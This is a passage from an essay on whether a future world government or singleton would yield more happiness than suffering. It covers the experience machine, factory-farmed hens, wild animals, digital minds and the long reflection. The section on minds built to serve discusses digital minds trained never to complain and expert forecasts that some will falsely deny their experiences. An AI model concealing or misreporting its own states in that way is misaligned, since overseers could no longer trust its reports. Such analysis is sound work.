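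This matters for how the republic finds out what its citizens want. If it infers their wants from their behavior, it will serve their cravings, and companies or politicians could use advanced technology to create more of them. Asking people what they want once they have thought about it should give better results. Most addicts would like to be free of their craving, and a government that acted on that wish would help them. Berridge's work shows that wanting and liking can separate, but not that they usually do. In the surveys, people's choices closely matched what they expected to make them happy, which suggests that most considered wants are not cravings of this kind.

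### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. While plugged in, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while actually floating in a tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and that this shows we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Philosophers usually discuss the experience machine as an objection to hedonism, but it also matters for predicting how people would live under a world republic. Such a government might be able to build these machines, and citizens who refused them would give up an enormous amount of pleasure. When Dan Weijers put the standard scenario to people, more than four in five refused.

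Their reasons may have little to do with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to risk aversion and to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. He had tested this in 2010 by asking people whether they would unplug if they learned that their whole life so far had been a simulation. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay in the machine when the life outside was a prisoner's, and about half chose to stay when it was that of a rich artist in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more should have left.

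But the reversed story has its own status quo, which is life in the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, therefore tried to design a scenario that favoured neither side. In one version, a stranger had already spent half of life inside a machine and half outside it, and had to choose between them. Opinion divided almost evenly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also covers a version in which a pill provides the pleasant experiences instead of a machine. With this less drastic option, the share of people who accepted rose from about three in ten to about half.

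These results weaken Nozick's objection to hedonism, since a preference that depends on the starting point is poor evidence of what is good for us. They are much less reassuring for the optimist, because a government that gives people what they want will also respect their preference for the status quo. Most citizens will stay where they started, whether inside the machine or outside it. Two republics with equally sensible voters could then end up with very different amounts of pleasure because they began with different habits.

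People can refuse the machine and still live happily. Most participants in these experiments preferred an ordinary life, which they presumably expected to be decent, to a blissful illusion, and none chose a miserable life instead.

### When the government can deliver almost anything

Today it makes little practical difference whether we give people pleasure or what they want. A malaria net or a pension helps with both. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) treats this overlap as an accident of present circumstances. Money, education and health are useful for almost any purpose, and the other things people want, such as friendship, usually make them feel better too.

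William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop the point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). A hedonist and a preference theorist both want people to be healthy, although neither regards health as good in itself. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the two have to turn to what they value for its own sake, which technology also lets them pursue much more precisely. Improving a life by one theory's standard could then even make it worse by the other's. A life optimised for bliss might become a uniform pleasant state in which the person has fewer and fewer preferences left to satisfy, while one optimised for satisfied preferences might contain very little pleasure.

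A numerical example shows how this could affect net experience. Suppose a citizen has 100 units of resources. She uses 20 of them for perfect health, and each of these adds one unit of pleasure to her life. She uses the other 80 on a difficult project that gives her a sense of purpose, and each of these adds a tenth of a unit of suffering. Her net experience is 20 minus 8, or plus 12. If the government becomes ten times as rich and gives her 1,000 units, perfect health still takes only 20, so she uses the other 980 on the project. Her net experience falls to 20 minus 98, or minus 78.

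She could do this even if she cared more about happiness than about purpose. The figures from the Cornell students, 0.46 for happiness and 0.12 for purpose, very roughly suggest that happiness mattered almost four times as much to them. If those weights stayed fixed, she would still accept a tenth of a unit of suffering for one unit of purpose, however much she was already suffering. But real weights are unlikely to stay fixed. The students were comparing fairly comfortable options, and most people mind additional suffering more when they are already miserable. They also tend to feel they have enough purpose long before it takes over their lives.

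A government rich enough to expand the project tenfold could probably also find a way to make it painless, and the citizen would have no reason to object unless she thought the pain was part of the achievement. Forethought makes a similar point about compromise between moral views. If hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. The two aims conflict only when someone insists on maximizing one of them. Similarly, citizens who want meaningful lives could also enjoy them.

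Some wants can't be satisfied for everyone, however much power a government has. The Cornell students gave some weight to social status, and only a few people can be near the top of a ranking. Forethought imagines people in a very rich civilisation who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have. If everybody competes this way, the republic could spend almost everything on the competition and leave its citizens no more satisfied than before. This would mostly waste resources, and would reduce the total only if losing hurt or the work made somebody suffer.

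### Whether self-interest is enough

The future might go well even if citizens don't care about total happiness, as long as they each pursue their own. Forethought compares this to wealth. Very few people in history have tried to make the whole world rich, but it has become far richer because trade benefits both sides. If people pursued their own well-being as effectively as they have pursued their own wealth, they might make the future extremely good without meaning to.

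MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument could succeed if value is the total of everyone's welfare and conscious experience gives us direct access to goodness, so that anyone who has a truly good experience tends to recognise it as good. Selfish people would then keep discovering the best experiences and seeking more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both views but don't recommend being confident in either. They add that the very best experiences might be so alien that no existing person could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, nobody would seek those experiences out of self-interest.

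Forethought thinks that, without these views, the link between self-interest and the overall good is too weak to bring about a future that is mostly as good as it could be. Self-interested people might not bother to create additional happy lives. They might neglect goods that benefit nobody in particular, such as the beauty of nature, if such goods exist. They might misjudge their own good, or reasonably decline to become machines for producing pleasure. They might also create servants whose lives are bad, if this benefits them.

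Most of these failures only make the future less good than it could be. Uncreated lives and neglected landscapes don't change the total of happiness minus suffering, and a citizen who chooses a pleasant evening with friends over ecstasy still adds to it. Only the servants' suffering clearly risks making the total negative, because theirs is the only case in which self-interest creates suffering.

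Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. Animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even this future could lose most of its possible value, partly because it is so small. On Bostrom's estimates, a single star could run a hundred trillion times as many minds. Even so, this future clearly contains more happiness than suffering.

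Selfish desires might even produce pleasure on a very large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought note that some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want thousands of blissful copies of themselves. They raise this as a reason to doubt that rich people will become altruistic. Satisfying these desires would still improve net experience, since a blissful copy adds as much to the total whether its creator was selfish or generous.

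### Why the citizens could still be well above zero

The evidence that people's wants don't track their happiness is strongest at the top of the happiness scale. People turn down ecstasy, take better-paid jobs that make them less happy and pick the prestigious hospital over the pleasant one. But to keep total happiness above total suffering, they only have to avoid lives that feel worse than nothing, and their wants match their feelings much more closely at that end of the scale. Very few people refuse an anaesthetic, for example, though many would refuse an experience machine. A government that gave its citizens what they wanted would begin by ending most disease, poverty and chronic pain, which account for a great deal of human misery.

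Happiness could outweigh suffering even if many people's choices made them miserable. Suppose that 17% of citizens made such choices, matching the 17% of answers in which choice and expected happiness disagreed. This assumption is much harsher than the survey results, since people who preferred the higher salary were not choosing misery. The unhappy citizens would still have to suffer nearly five times as intensely as the others enjoyed themselves before the total reached zero.

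Present-day life, without a world government, gives some further support. When Moeck and colleagues prompted people during the day to rate their feelings, good feelings averaged 43 and bad feelings 24. We can't subtract one number from the other to get net experience, because a point of "relaxed" may not equal a point of "anxious". The participants were also volunteers in Australia, mostly women, so they don't represent humanity. But their ordinary hours don't appear to have been mostly bad.

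Rare, extreme suffering is a bigger worry, because it is hard to see in averages and voters may overlook it. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Benjamin and other colleagues asked people to choose between small improvements in pairs drawn from 136 aspects of life, and anxiety levels "barely registered in importance". People also have preferences about how others are treated. A majority might want criminals to suffer in prison, or might find a drug or device that relieves a minority's pain unnatural and vote to ban it. The prisoners and patients would suffer even if the majority were perfectly right about what makes its own members feel well. It would take a lot of such cruelty to outweigh everyone else's happiness, but a permanent government could keep it up for a very long time.

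### Why some philosophers would see no loss

A hedonist will regard any life less happy than the happiest one available as a loss to the person who lives it, but a preference theorist can deny this. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, sets out the usual objection to hedonism. If welfare consists only in pleasure, then someone who takes pleasure in achievements that never happened is as well off as someone who takes the same pleasure in real ones. Many people find this hard to accept. On a preference theory, a medical student who knowingly gives up some happiness to work at a more prestigious hospital, and gets the prestige, has a better life than she would have had at the hospital where she would have been happier.

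Raibley points out that many versions of the simplest preference theory imply, oddly, that satisfying a compulsion to wash one's hands benefits a person as much as fulfilling their deepest concerns. Raibley prefers a theory on which people benefit from realising their values, meaning the aims and relationships they identify with and care about for their own sake. A government following that theory would pay little attention to the kind of cravings Berridge studies. But it might focus even less on pleasure, since people often identify more with their work or their children than with feeling good. Many supporters of the theory do count pain and anxiety as directly bad for a person, which would give the government a separate reason to prevent them.

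Preference theorists can object to some gaps between wants and feelings. If a man moves to the coast because he wrongly expects to love it, most of them can say he is worse off, because he wouldn't have wanted to move if he had known how it would feel. If he expects to be lonely there and goes anyway to finish a book, they can say he got what he wanted. A hedonist would say his unhappiness makes his life worse in both cases.

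## Beings with no say in how they are treated

Farmed animals cannot vote, complain or go on strike, as citizens of a world republic could, and people decide whether these animals exist, how they live and when they die. Human rule over other animals is therefore the closest real example of one party having unchecked power over what others feel. A government's values reflect the welfare only of beings whose values it takes into account, so a republic could make all its citizens happy and still depend on the misery of others.

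The comparison is imperfect because humanity isn't a single controller, and competing farms have reasons to cut costs that a secure world government would lack. But the people who run these farms and buy from them mostly have ordinary human values, which are the values optimists expect a singleton to share.

### Farmed animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. Most were chickens. The total rose by 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The UN records fish by weight rather than by number, but the website Fishcount estimates that fish farms killed about 133 billion fish in 2022 (range 86 to 181 billion). Its estimate for farmed crustaceans is 630 billion, though whether shrimp can feel pain is much less certain.

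Most of these animals die young, so the number alive on any given day is much smaller. Our World in Data gives a rough estimate of 23 billion land animals in factory farms at any time. That is 74% of all farmed land animals and nearly three for every person.

A meat chicken now reaches 2.5 kg in 38 days, compared with 63 days in the 1960s. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* links this faster growth to leg disorders, inflamed skin and metabolic problems. *Slow and steady wins the race* cites studies that found lameness researchers think is painful in 30% of birds in Denmark and 57% across Britain and three other countries. Those studies are old, and breeding companies do select against leg disorders.

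The world also has about 8.3 billion laying hens. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* reports that most of them live in cages that give each bird less space than a sheet of A4 paper. A hen in a bare cage has no nest, nowhere to roost and nothing to forage in, and often pecks at herself or her neighbours. Farms often kill male chicks shortly after they hatch, because they will never lay eggs. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or in icy water without being stunned first.

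Researchers at the Welfare Footprint Institute try to add up such harms by estimating how long an average animal spends in each of four grades of pain, from "annoying" to "excruciating" (intolerable even for a few seconds). They estimate that caged hens spend most of their lives in some pain, but only about three minutes in excruciating pain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had three animal welfare scientists redo four of the institute's estimates for chickens. The institute's figures were consistently conservative, but the scientists' own estimates often differed from one another, so the time estimates are less precise than they appear.

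These estimates also leave out pleasure, so they can't show by themselves that a hen's life contains more suffering than happiness. But a hen that can't forage, bathe in dust or flap her wings has few obvious pleasures to offset the pain. Suffering seems likely to outweigh happiness for hens in bare cages, though this is less certain for animals in better conditions.

### How suffering arises when nobody wants it

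Hardly anyone in the egg business wants hens to suffer. Buyers want cheap eggs, so breeders keep the birds that lay the most. Commercial hens laid about 80 eggs a year in 1900 and now lay about 300, while their wild ancestor lays around a dozen. Eggshells need calcium, and hens seem to take some of it from their skeletons. Their bones become brittle, and the keel, or breastbone, often breaks. If a hen still lays enough eggs to pay for her feed, the farmer has no financial reason to want a sturdier bird.

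This is incidental suffering, a by-product of pursuing another aim. Farmers have a reason to prevent suffering that costs them money, as when chicks die or a slaughterhouse downgrades a damaged carcass. The market therefore tends to reduce only the suffering that lowers output.

A little sympathy may not change this. Suppose a fast-growing breed earns a farmer ten cents more per bird than a slower one, but each bird spends 33 more hours in pain. A farmer who would pay a tenth of a cent to spare a bird an hour of pain will still choose the fast-growing breed, because avoiding the extra pain is worth only 3.3 cents to them. The farmer would have to care about three times as much to choose the slower breed.

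Many people object to these conditions when asked to. About 1.4 million EU citizens signed "End the Cage Age", a petition to ban cages for several kinds of farmed animal, and it passed the signature threshold in 18 member states. A petition is weaker evidence than an opinion poll, because people who don't care don't sign, and 1.4 million is only about 0.3% of the EU's population. People's purchases suggest less concern. The average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, according to Sentient Media. In the EU, 34.5% of hens were still in cages in 2025.

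Someone can sincerely oppose keeping hens in cages and still buy the cheapest eggs, because a single purchase has almost no effect on how farms operate and the hen is out of sight. A controller that learned human values from shopping receipts would conclude that people barely care about hens, while one that learned from petitions would conclude that at least some people care a lot. The two controllers might treat animals very differently, although both would be copying human values.

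### Laws, better cages and cheap substitutes

An optimist can point out that people with power over animals have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1999 the EU agreed to ban bare battery cages for hens from 2012. Many farms switched to enriched cages, which must provide a nest, a perch and at least 750 cm² per hen, slightly more than a sheet of A4.

In 2021, after the petition, the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages. It missed that deadline, and in November 2026 the General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had failed in its duty to set a new timeline (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026). Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports that the Commission had by then planned new rules for hens, meat chickens and pigs, but not for ducks or rabbits. Around 300 million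 farmed animals are still in cages across the EU, according to Compassion in World Farming's *It’s time to end cages*.

A leaked draft of the poultry rules would give existing egg farms 12 years to remove their cages. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), the Commission plans to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and the last cages might go in 2040. That would be 22 years, or at least 14 generations of laying hens, after the petition began. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, and apply comparable standards to imported poultry. The Commission expects these changes to raise egg prices by about 0.53%.

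The low price of such reforms supports both sides. A very rich singleton could presumably afford them many times over, and could stop farms from undercutting one another. But Europeans could already afford them, and many hens will still spend their lives in cages while farms convert.

Welfare laws could save the argument for optimism only if they spread faster than people find new ways to use other beings, and reach the least popular of those beings before lock-in. So far they have done neither. The 135 million hens in EU cages are about 0.6% of the land animals on factory farms, so even a complete European ban on cages would not help almost all of those animals.

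Better conditions would also have to make lives good, which is harder than making them less bad. Moving a hen from a battery cage to an indoor cage-free system reduces the time she spends in "disabling" pain, the second-worst grade, by an estimated 63%, and reduces milder pain by similar proportions. But Our World in Data estimates that cage-free hens are still in pain or discomfort for over a third of the year, often because they lay so many eggs. Broken bones may become more common. *Fear, anxiety, and production in laying hens with healed keel bone fractures* cites a review in which keel fractures affected an average of 23% of hens in conventional cages and 63% in single-tier cage-free systems, although both figures varied greatly between flocks.

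Breeding can address more of the cause. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities* that slower-growing meat chickens spend at least 33 fewer hours in intense pain than fast-growing ones. Abeyesinghe, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report in *Stakeholder views on shifting UK chicken meat production to slower-growing broilers* that 104 retailers, restaurants and caterers in Britain had pledged to meet by 2026 a standard that includes such breeds.

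Cheap substitutes would end the practice more completely. If meat grown from cells or made from plants tasted as good as chicken and cost less, most chicken farms would close even if people cared no more about chickens than they do now. There is good reason to expect this eventually, because a chicken uses much of its feed to maintain a brain, feathers and a beating heart, which a factory that makes only meat doesn't need. A civilisation spread across many stars seems unlikely to still keep hens in cages for eggs.

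The optimist's argument holds only if, for everything a powerful party might want, the most efficient way to get it involves no suffering. Tractors fit this pattern because they replaced horses at the plough. Chicken breeding doesn't, because it made the birds grow faster but gave them worse legs. The argument for suffering-free substitutes is strongest when an animal's feelings contribute nothing to the product, as with meat, and weaker when the product is the work of a mind.

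### Wild animals

Most suffering in the wild is unrelated to human aims. But a singleton that controlled a whole planet could prevent at least some of it, and would be responsible if it chose not to.

In *The asymmetry and the far future*, Halstead cites the philosopher Oscar Horta's claim that the overwhelming majority of animals die soon after they come into existence, by starving or being eaten alive by predators. Such claims rest mostly on arithmetic. If a population stays the same size, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. So if a pair of fish produces 10,000 young, about 9,998 of them must die before breeding.

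Whether suffering outweighs happiness also depends on how long the young suffer and whether they can feel at all. Suppose the two survivors live for two years each. If each of the other young fish suffers for one minute, their suffering adds up to about a week. The survivors' four years of life can outweigh that if their pleasure is, on average, more than about 0.5% as intense as the others' suffering. If each of the others suffers for a whole day instead, the survivors' pleasure would have to be almost seven times as intense as that suffering. Many eggs and larvae also die before they have developed much of a nervous system, and may feel nothing.

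Evolutionary theory doesn't settle the dispute either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019, Groff and Ng found an error in the 1995 model and concluded that the corrected version leaves the question open. In the corrected model, a higher rate of failure to reproduce can raise or lower a species' average welfare. Halstead claims only that an enormous number of wild animals have bad lives, and doesn't take a side on the overall balance.

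More importantly for the optimist, he expects an AI to care about wild animals as little as most people do, whether people program its goals or it learns them from us. So even if a singleton's values correlated with human values, as the optimist assumes, that might not help these animals.

Even if only a few citizens of a rich world republic wanted to prevent famines among wild animals, the government could help them do so at very little cost to everyone else, as long as the rest were indifferent rather than opposed. Opposition is more likely to come from people who value wilderness and don't want anyone to manage it.

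The effect of wild animal suffering on the total depends on whether wildlife spreads beyond Earth. By Bostrom's estimates, a single star could power so many digital minds that the animals on one planet would hardly affect the balance of happiness and suffering. Animal suffering could matter much more if people who love nature filled thousands of other planets with forests and oceans, or simulated such habitats in detail, without considering how the animals felt.

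### Minds built to serve

A digital mind, meaning a computer system that can feel, would be even more dependent on its makers than a hen is on her breeders. Breeders took about a century to raise a hen's output from 80 eggs a year to 300, but a company might be able to redesign a digital mind in a day and copy it a million times.

A company that wants a mind to do accounts all day could build one that loves the work. That mind's contentment would add to net experience as much as anyone else's, even though some people find the idea of contented servants repugnant. The company could also build a mind that constantly wants to do accounts but takes no pleasure in them, since wanting and liking can occur separately, as they did in Berridge's rats. Or it could leave the mind's feelings unchanged and train it never to complain. If complaints are the only part of the mind's misery that affects profits,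 this training might well be the cheapest option.

A customer might not be able to tell whether a digital mind is serving willingly or suffering silently. A lame chicken limps, but a suffering digital mind could perform perfectly and cheerfully deny that it feels anything. Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of experts, noted that companies already train AI systems not to claim consciousness. The median participant expected 11.5% of digital minds to deny their experiences falsely and systematically ten years after the first one existed, and the mean estimate was 23%. A government that relied on complaints to find out who was suffering would miss these minds.

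Engineers could avoid the problem if they knew how to make workers that feel nothing. When asked what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally, one large group of participants answered none or almost none, and another answered most or all. If feelings emerge as a side effect of making systems more capable, nobody will have chosen whether those feelings are pleasant.

### What the experts expect

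Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

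The survey counted only minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly equal to a human's. For the questions about what these minds would be like, participants had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Some of their answers follow.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% | – |
| Total welfare of digital minds after ten years, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive) | 5 | 4.4 |
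| Share of that welfare in minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Share of that welfare arising before release, as in training | 10% | 23.1% |

On the seven-point scale, 4 is roughly neutral, so the average expert was slightly optimistic, though 20% of the 52 respondents expected a negative total. The optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy minds might work better and sell better, and that they could alter themselves to avoid bad feelings. The pessimists expected developers to optimise for usefulness and neglect welfare, and worried about painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection. Both sets of reasons are plausible, and the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will have an incentive to care about the minds' welfare.

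This forecast is fairly weak support for the view that pleasure will greatly exceed suffering. A median of 5 is only one step above neutral, and the scale doesn't define how much pleasure that step represents. The forecast also covers only the first ten years, when many competing companies would presumably be making digital minds. A singleton might treat them much better or much worse. The survey also left out minds with less than human capacity, so it doesn't cover a civilisation that runs on vast numbers of simpler minds, perhaps comparable to chickens.

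Minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity are called "super-beneficiaries". Participants most often answered that these minds would account for none of the total welfare after ten years. They doubted that anyone would know how to build them so soon, or have a commercial reason to. Those who took the possibility more seriously pointed out that a mind on fast hardware could have far more experiences per second than a human, so a few such minds might make up most of the total. Super-beneficiaries could also suffer on the same scale, despite their name.

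### When the badly treated outweigh the happy

Suppose a civilisation contains 1,000 minds. Rulers and workers have the same capacity for feeling, except in the last two rows of the table, where one mind has a thousand times as much. Positive numbers represent pleasure and negative numbers represent suffering.

| Rulers | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 450 at +10 | 550 at −5 | +1,750 |
| 450 at +10 | 550 at −10 | −1,000 |
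| 10 at +10 | 990 at −0.2 | −98 |
| 10 at +10 | 940 at +1 and 50 at −10 | +540 |
| 1 at +10,000 | 999 at −5 | +5,005 |
| 999 at +10 | 1 at −10,000 | −10 |

In the second row, the workers are only a small majority, but their suffering outweighs the rulers' happiness because it is equally intense. When there are 99 workers for every ruler, as in the third row, even very mild discomfort among the workers outweighs the ruler's happiness. The fourth row has the same number of workers, and 50 of them suffer badly, but the total is positive because the others are mildly content. The last two rows show that a single mind with an enormous capacity for feeling could greatly affect the total.

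The same method gives a rough estimate for the present. There are 8 billion people and 23 billion animals on factory farms, all treated here as chickens. If a chicken's capacity for feeling is a tenth of a human's, a number Rethink Priorities uses only as an illustration, the animals have about as much capacity as 2.3 billion humans. Their suffering would then outweigh human happiness if, relative to capacity, the average animal suffered more than about 3.5 times as intensely as the average person is happy. If chickens had the same capacity as humans, the threshold would be about 0.35 times. Including farmed fish would lower it further, if they suffer too. Small changes in these assumptions can therefore determine whether happiness exceeds suffering among humans and their farmed animals today.

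In a future with digital minds, the ratio could be much more extreme. The median expert in the survey expected that, within ten years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a trillion humans, or 125 times as much as 8 billion people have. If those 8 billion people lived at +10 on the table's scale, an average of −0.08 among the digital minds would cancel out the humans' happiness, and an average of +0.08 would double the total.

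## A controller that reflects on its values before acting

Most people who buy the cheapest eggs have not thought for long about hens. Suppose that a controller, before settling space or building any digital workers, asked what it would value if it knew all the relevant facts and had reflected for a very long time, with advice from AI systems that reason far better than any human, and then acted on the answer. An optimist should find this controller more reassuring than most, because it would have every opportunity to notice its mistakes about hens and digital minds. But its reasoning might also lead it to aims that have little to do with how anyone feels.

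### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed reflection of this kind as the goal for a superintelligent AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls that choice Fred's "volition".

For harder questions, the AI would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside everyone else. The wish to be a better person matters most when someone wants to do something cruel. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and the AI predicts that this belief will grow stronger. It would leave the killing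 out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

The AI would then look for wishes that many people's volitions share and few strongly oppose. It would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Where people's future choices are too hard to predict, the AI would leave their options open. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the project should fail visibly and do no harm.

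Yudkowsky expects kindness to survive this process better than hatred. He reasons that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, add up.

The shared volition needn't rule for ever, since its first act might be to design a better replacement. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later paper with the same main title, defends this indirect approach, arguing that programming one moral theory into a machine would raise many philosophical and ethical difficulties.

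### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest something similar for humanity as a whole. They think that once people have made extinction very unlikely, they should spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* page lists suggested lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

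*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces two interviews in which MacAskill describes how such reflection might work. Perhaps 10 billion people would debate what is right for 10,000 years. AI systems could offer arguments and create new experiences for people to learn from, but people would make the moral judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. If people still disagreed at the end, they might compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and other parts pursuing pure bliss.

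More recent versions of the long reflection are less rigid. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats it as one possible form of "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

Critics object that making civilisation safe enough to reflect would require irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions people were meant to reflect on. The economist Robin Hanson adds that preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take something like a world government, and that people might grow so used to a static world of debate that they never ended it. A singleton already has the power to impose such a pause, but if the pause never ended, the balance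 of pleasure and suffering would depend entirely on how people and animals lived during it.

If the pause ends, it will hardly affect the total. Suppose factory farming continued at its present scale for all 10,000 years, with 23 billion animals alive at any time. That would be 230 trillion years of animal life. On Bostrom's estimates, the minds that a single star could power would together live through as many years in less than a thousandth of a second. Allowing the farms to continue would still be terrible for the animals, but an error carried into space would be far worse.

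### What counts as convergence

Forethought asks whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. It calls this outcome "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. In a singleton, "widespread" covers only those who make up the controller, which could mean most voters in a world republic or a single machine.

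The test also requires wanting to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting the good "de dicto". Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. She passes only if she wants to do whatever is best and so would change course after learning that something else was better.

Forethought doubts that many people want this. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but they would probably buy the present anyway. Other people might reflect only within limits, asking their AI advisers how best to serve their religion or the environment but never whether they are wrong about it. Politicians already choose advisers this way. It is also unclear whether a single ruler would reflect at all.

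### Present agreement and past progress

People already agree on a great deal, which is one reason to expect convergence. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle the facts and point out mistakes in reasoning.

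Much of this agreement, like that between hedonists and preference theorists, is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, and it may end when people can pursue what they value for its own sake. Forethought adds that people have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

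People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart as they reflect more. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. In this model, people who reflected for a hundred times as long would on average end up ten times as far apart.

Past moral progress is a second reason for hope. Prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved over the last few centuries, and World Values Survey data show that societies tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more as they industrialise and then move beyond industry. If views improved because people became wiser and better educated, further reflection might improve them again.

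But we judge the past by values that the past produced, so history would look like progress whatever had happened. Forethought also suggests explanations for the trend other than growing wisdom. Perhaps one wave of liberal values happened to win, and a German victory in the Second World War would have produced a more authoritarian world. Perhaps liberal societies do better economically, though they might not once human labour has no economic value. Or perhaps countries have grown more alike because this makes trade easier and war less likely. The trend is also disputed. A 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that Western countries and the rest of the world had moved further apart over 40 years on issues such as divorce and homosexuality.

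The most important objection for the balance of happiness and suffering is that women and enslaved people, who benefited from past progress, helped to change others' minds by arguing, protesting and organising. Chickens can't do this, so past progress is weakest as evidence about the beings whose suffering could dominate the total. *For A Deep Reflection* uses the same history more hopefully. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and today they might take factory farming. We are probably making serious mistakes too, which is a good reason to look for them before expanding, although reflection isn't guaranteed to find them.

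### If moral realism is true

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people from very different starting points could discover the same moral truths, much as they do in mathematics. Forethought considers WAM-convergence more likely if realism is true, but far from guaranteed, because the truth might seem alien to us and require us to do things we don't want to do.

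Whether people would act on moral truth depends partly on how moral belief works. Internalists hold that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat averse to stealing. In that case, people might avoid learning moral truths that would move them to act against their own interests, as some already avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think someone can believe stealing is wrong without being at all averse to it. A whole society could then discover the moral truth and ignore it, just as some people sincerely believe they should give to charity but never do. Advisers might not be able to help much, and Forethought compares their task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

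Weak moral motivation is less of a problem for keeping total happiness above total suffering. Nearly every moral theory counts suffering as bad, other things being equal. If the true theory does too, a very rich controller that cares only slightly about moral truth will still prevent suffering when doing so takes few resources.

Even if a controller found the true moral theory, that theory might not be mainly about experience. Forethought mentions the proliferation of life and of complex systems as things that might be good in themselves. If they turned out to matter far more than feelings, the controller could do exactly what was right and still create more suffering than pleasure.

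### If moral realism is false

If there are no moral facts, people can't converge by discovering them. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another from your point of view if you prefer it. People's preferences clearly differ, if only because each of us is much keener to avoid starving than to stop strangers from starving. A more refined subjectivist appeals to what an idealised version of you would prefer after learning more and resolving contradictions. Convergence then depends on whether everyone's idealised selves would agree.

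Forethought thinks people who reflect on their values probably wouldn't converge on the same ones, because ethics has too many "free parameters", meaning choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. The philosopher Derek Parfit saw no distinctive quality shared by quenching a fierce thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. If he was right, it is hard to see why two people would choose the same experience to fill the universe with, given the astronomical number of possible experiences.

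People who aren't utilitarians have even more to decide, including what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides welfare, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Their conclusions also depend on how they reflect, as do those of utilitarians. Someone who trusts simple theories will reach different conclusions from someone who trusts intuitions about particular cases. People may also differ in whether they accept any conclusion an argument leads to or stop once the conclusions look too strange.

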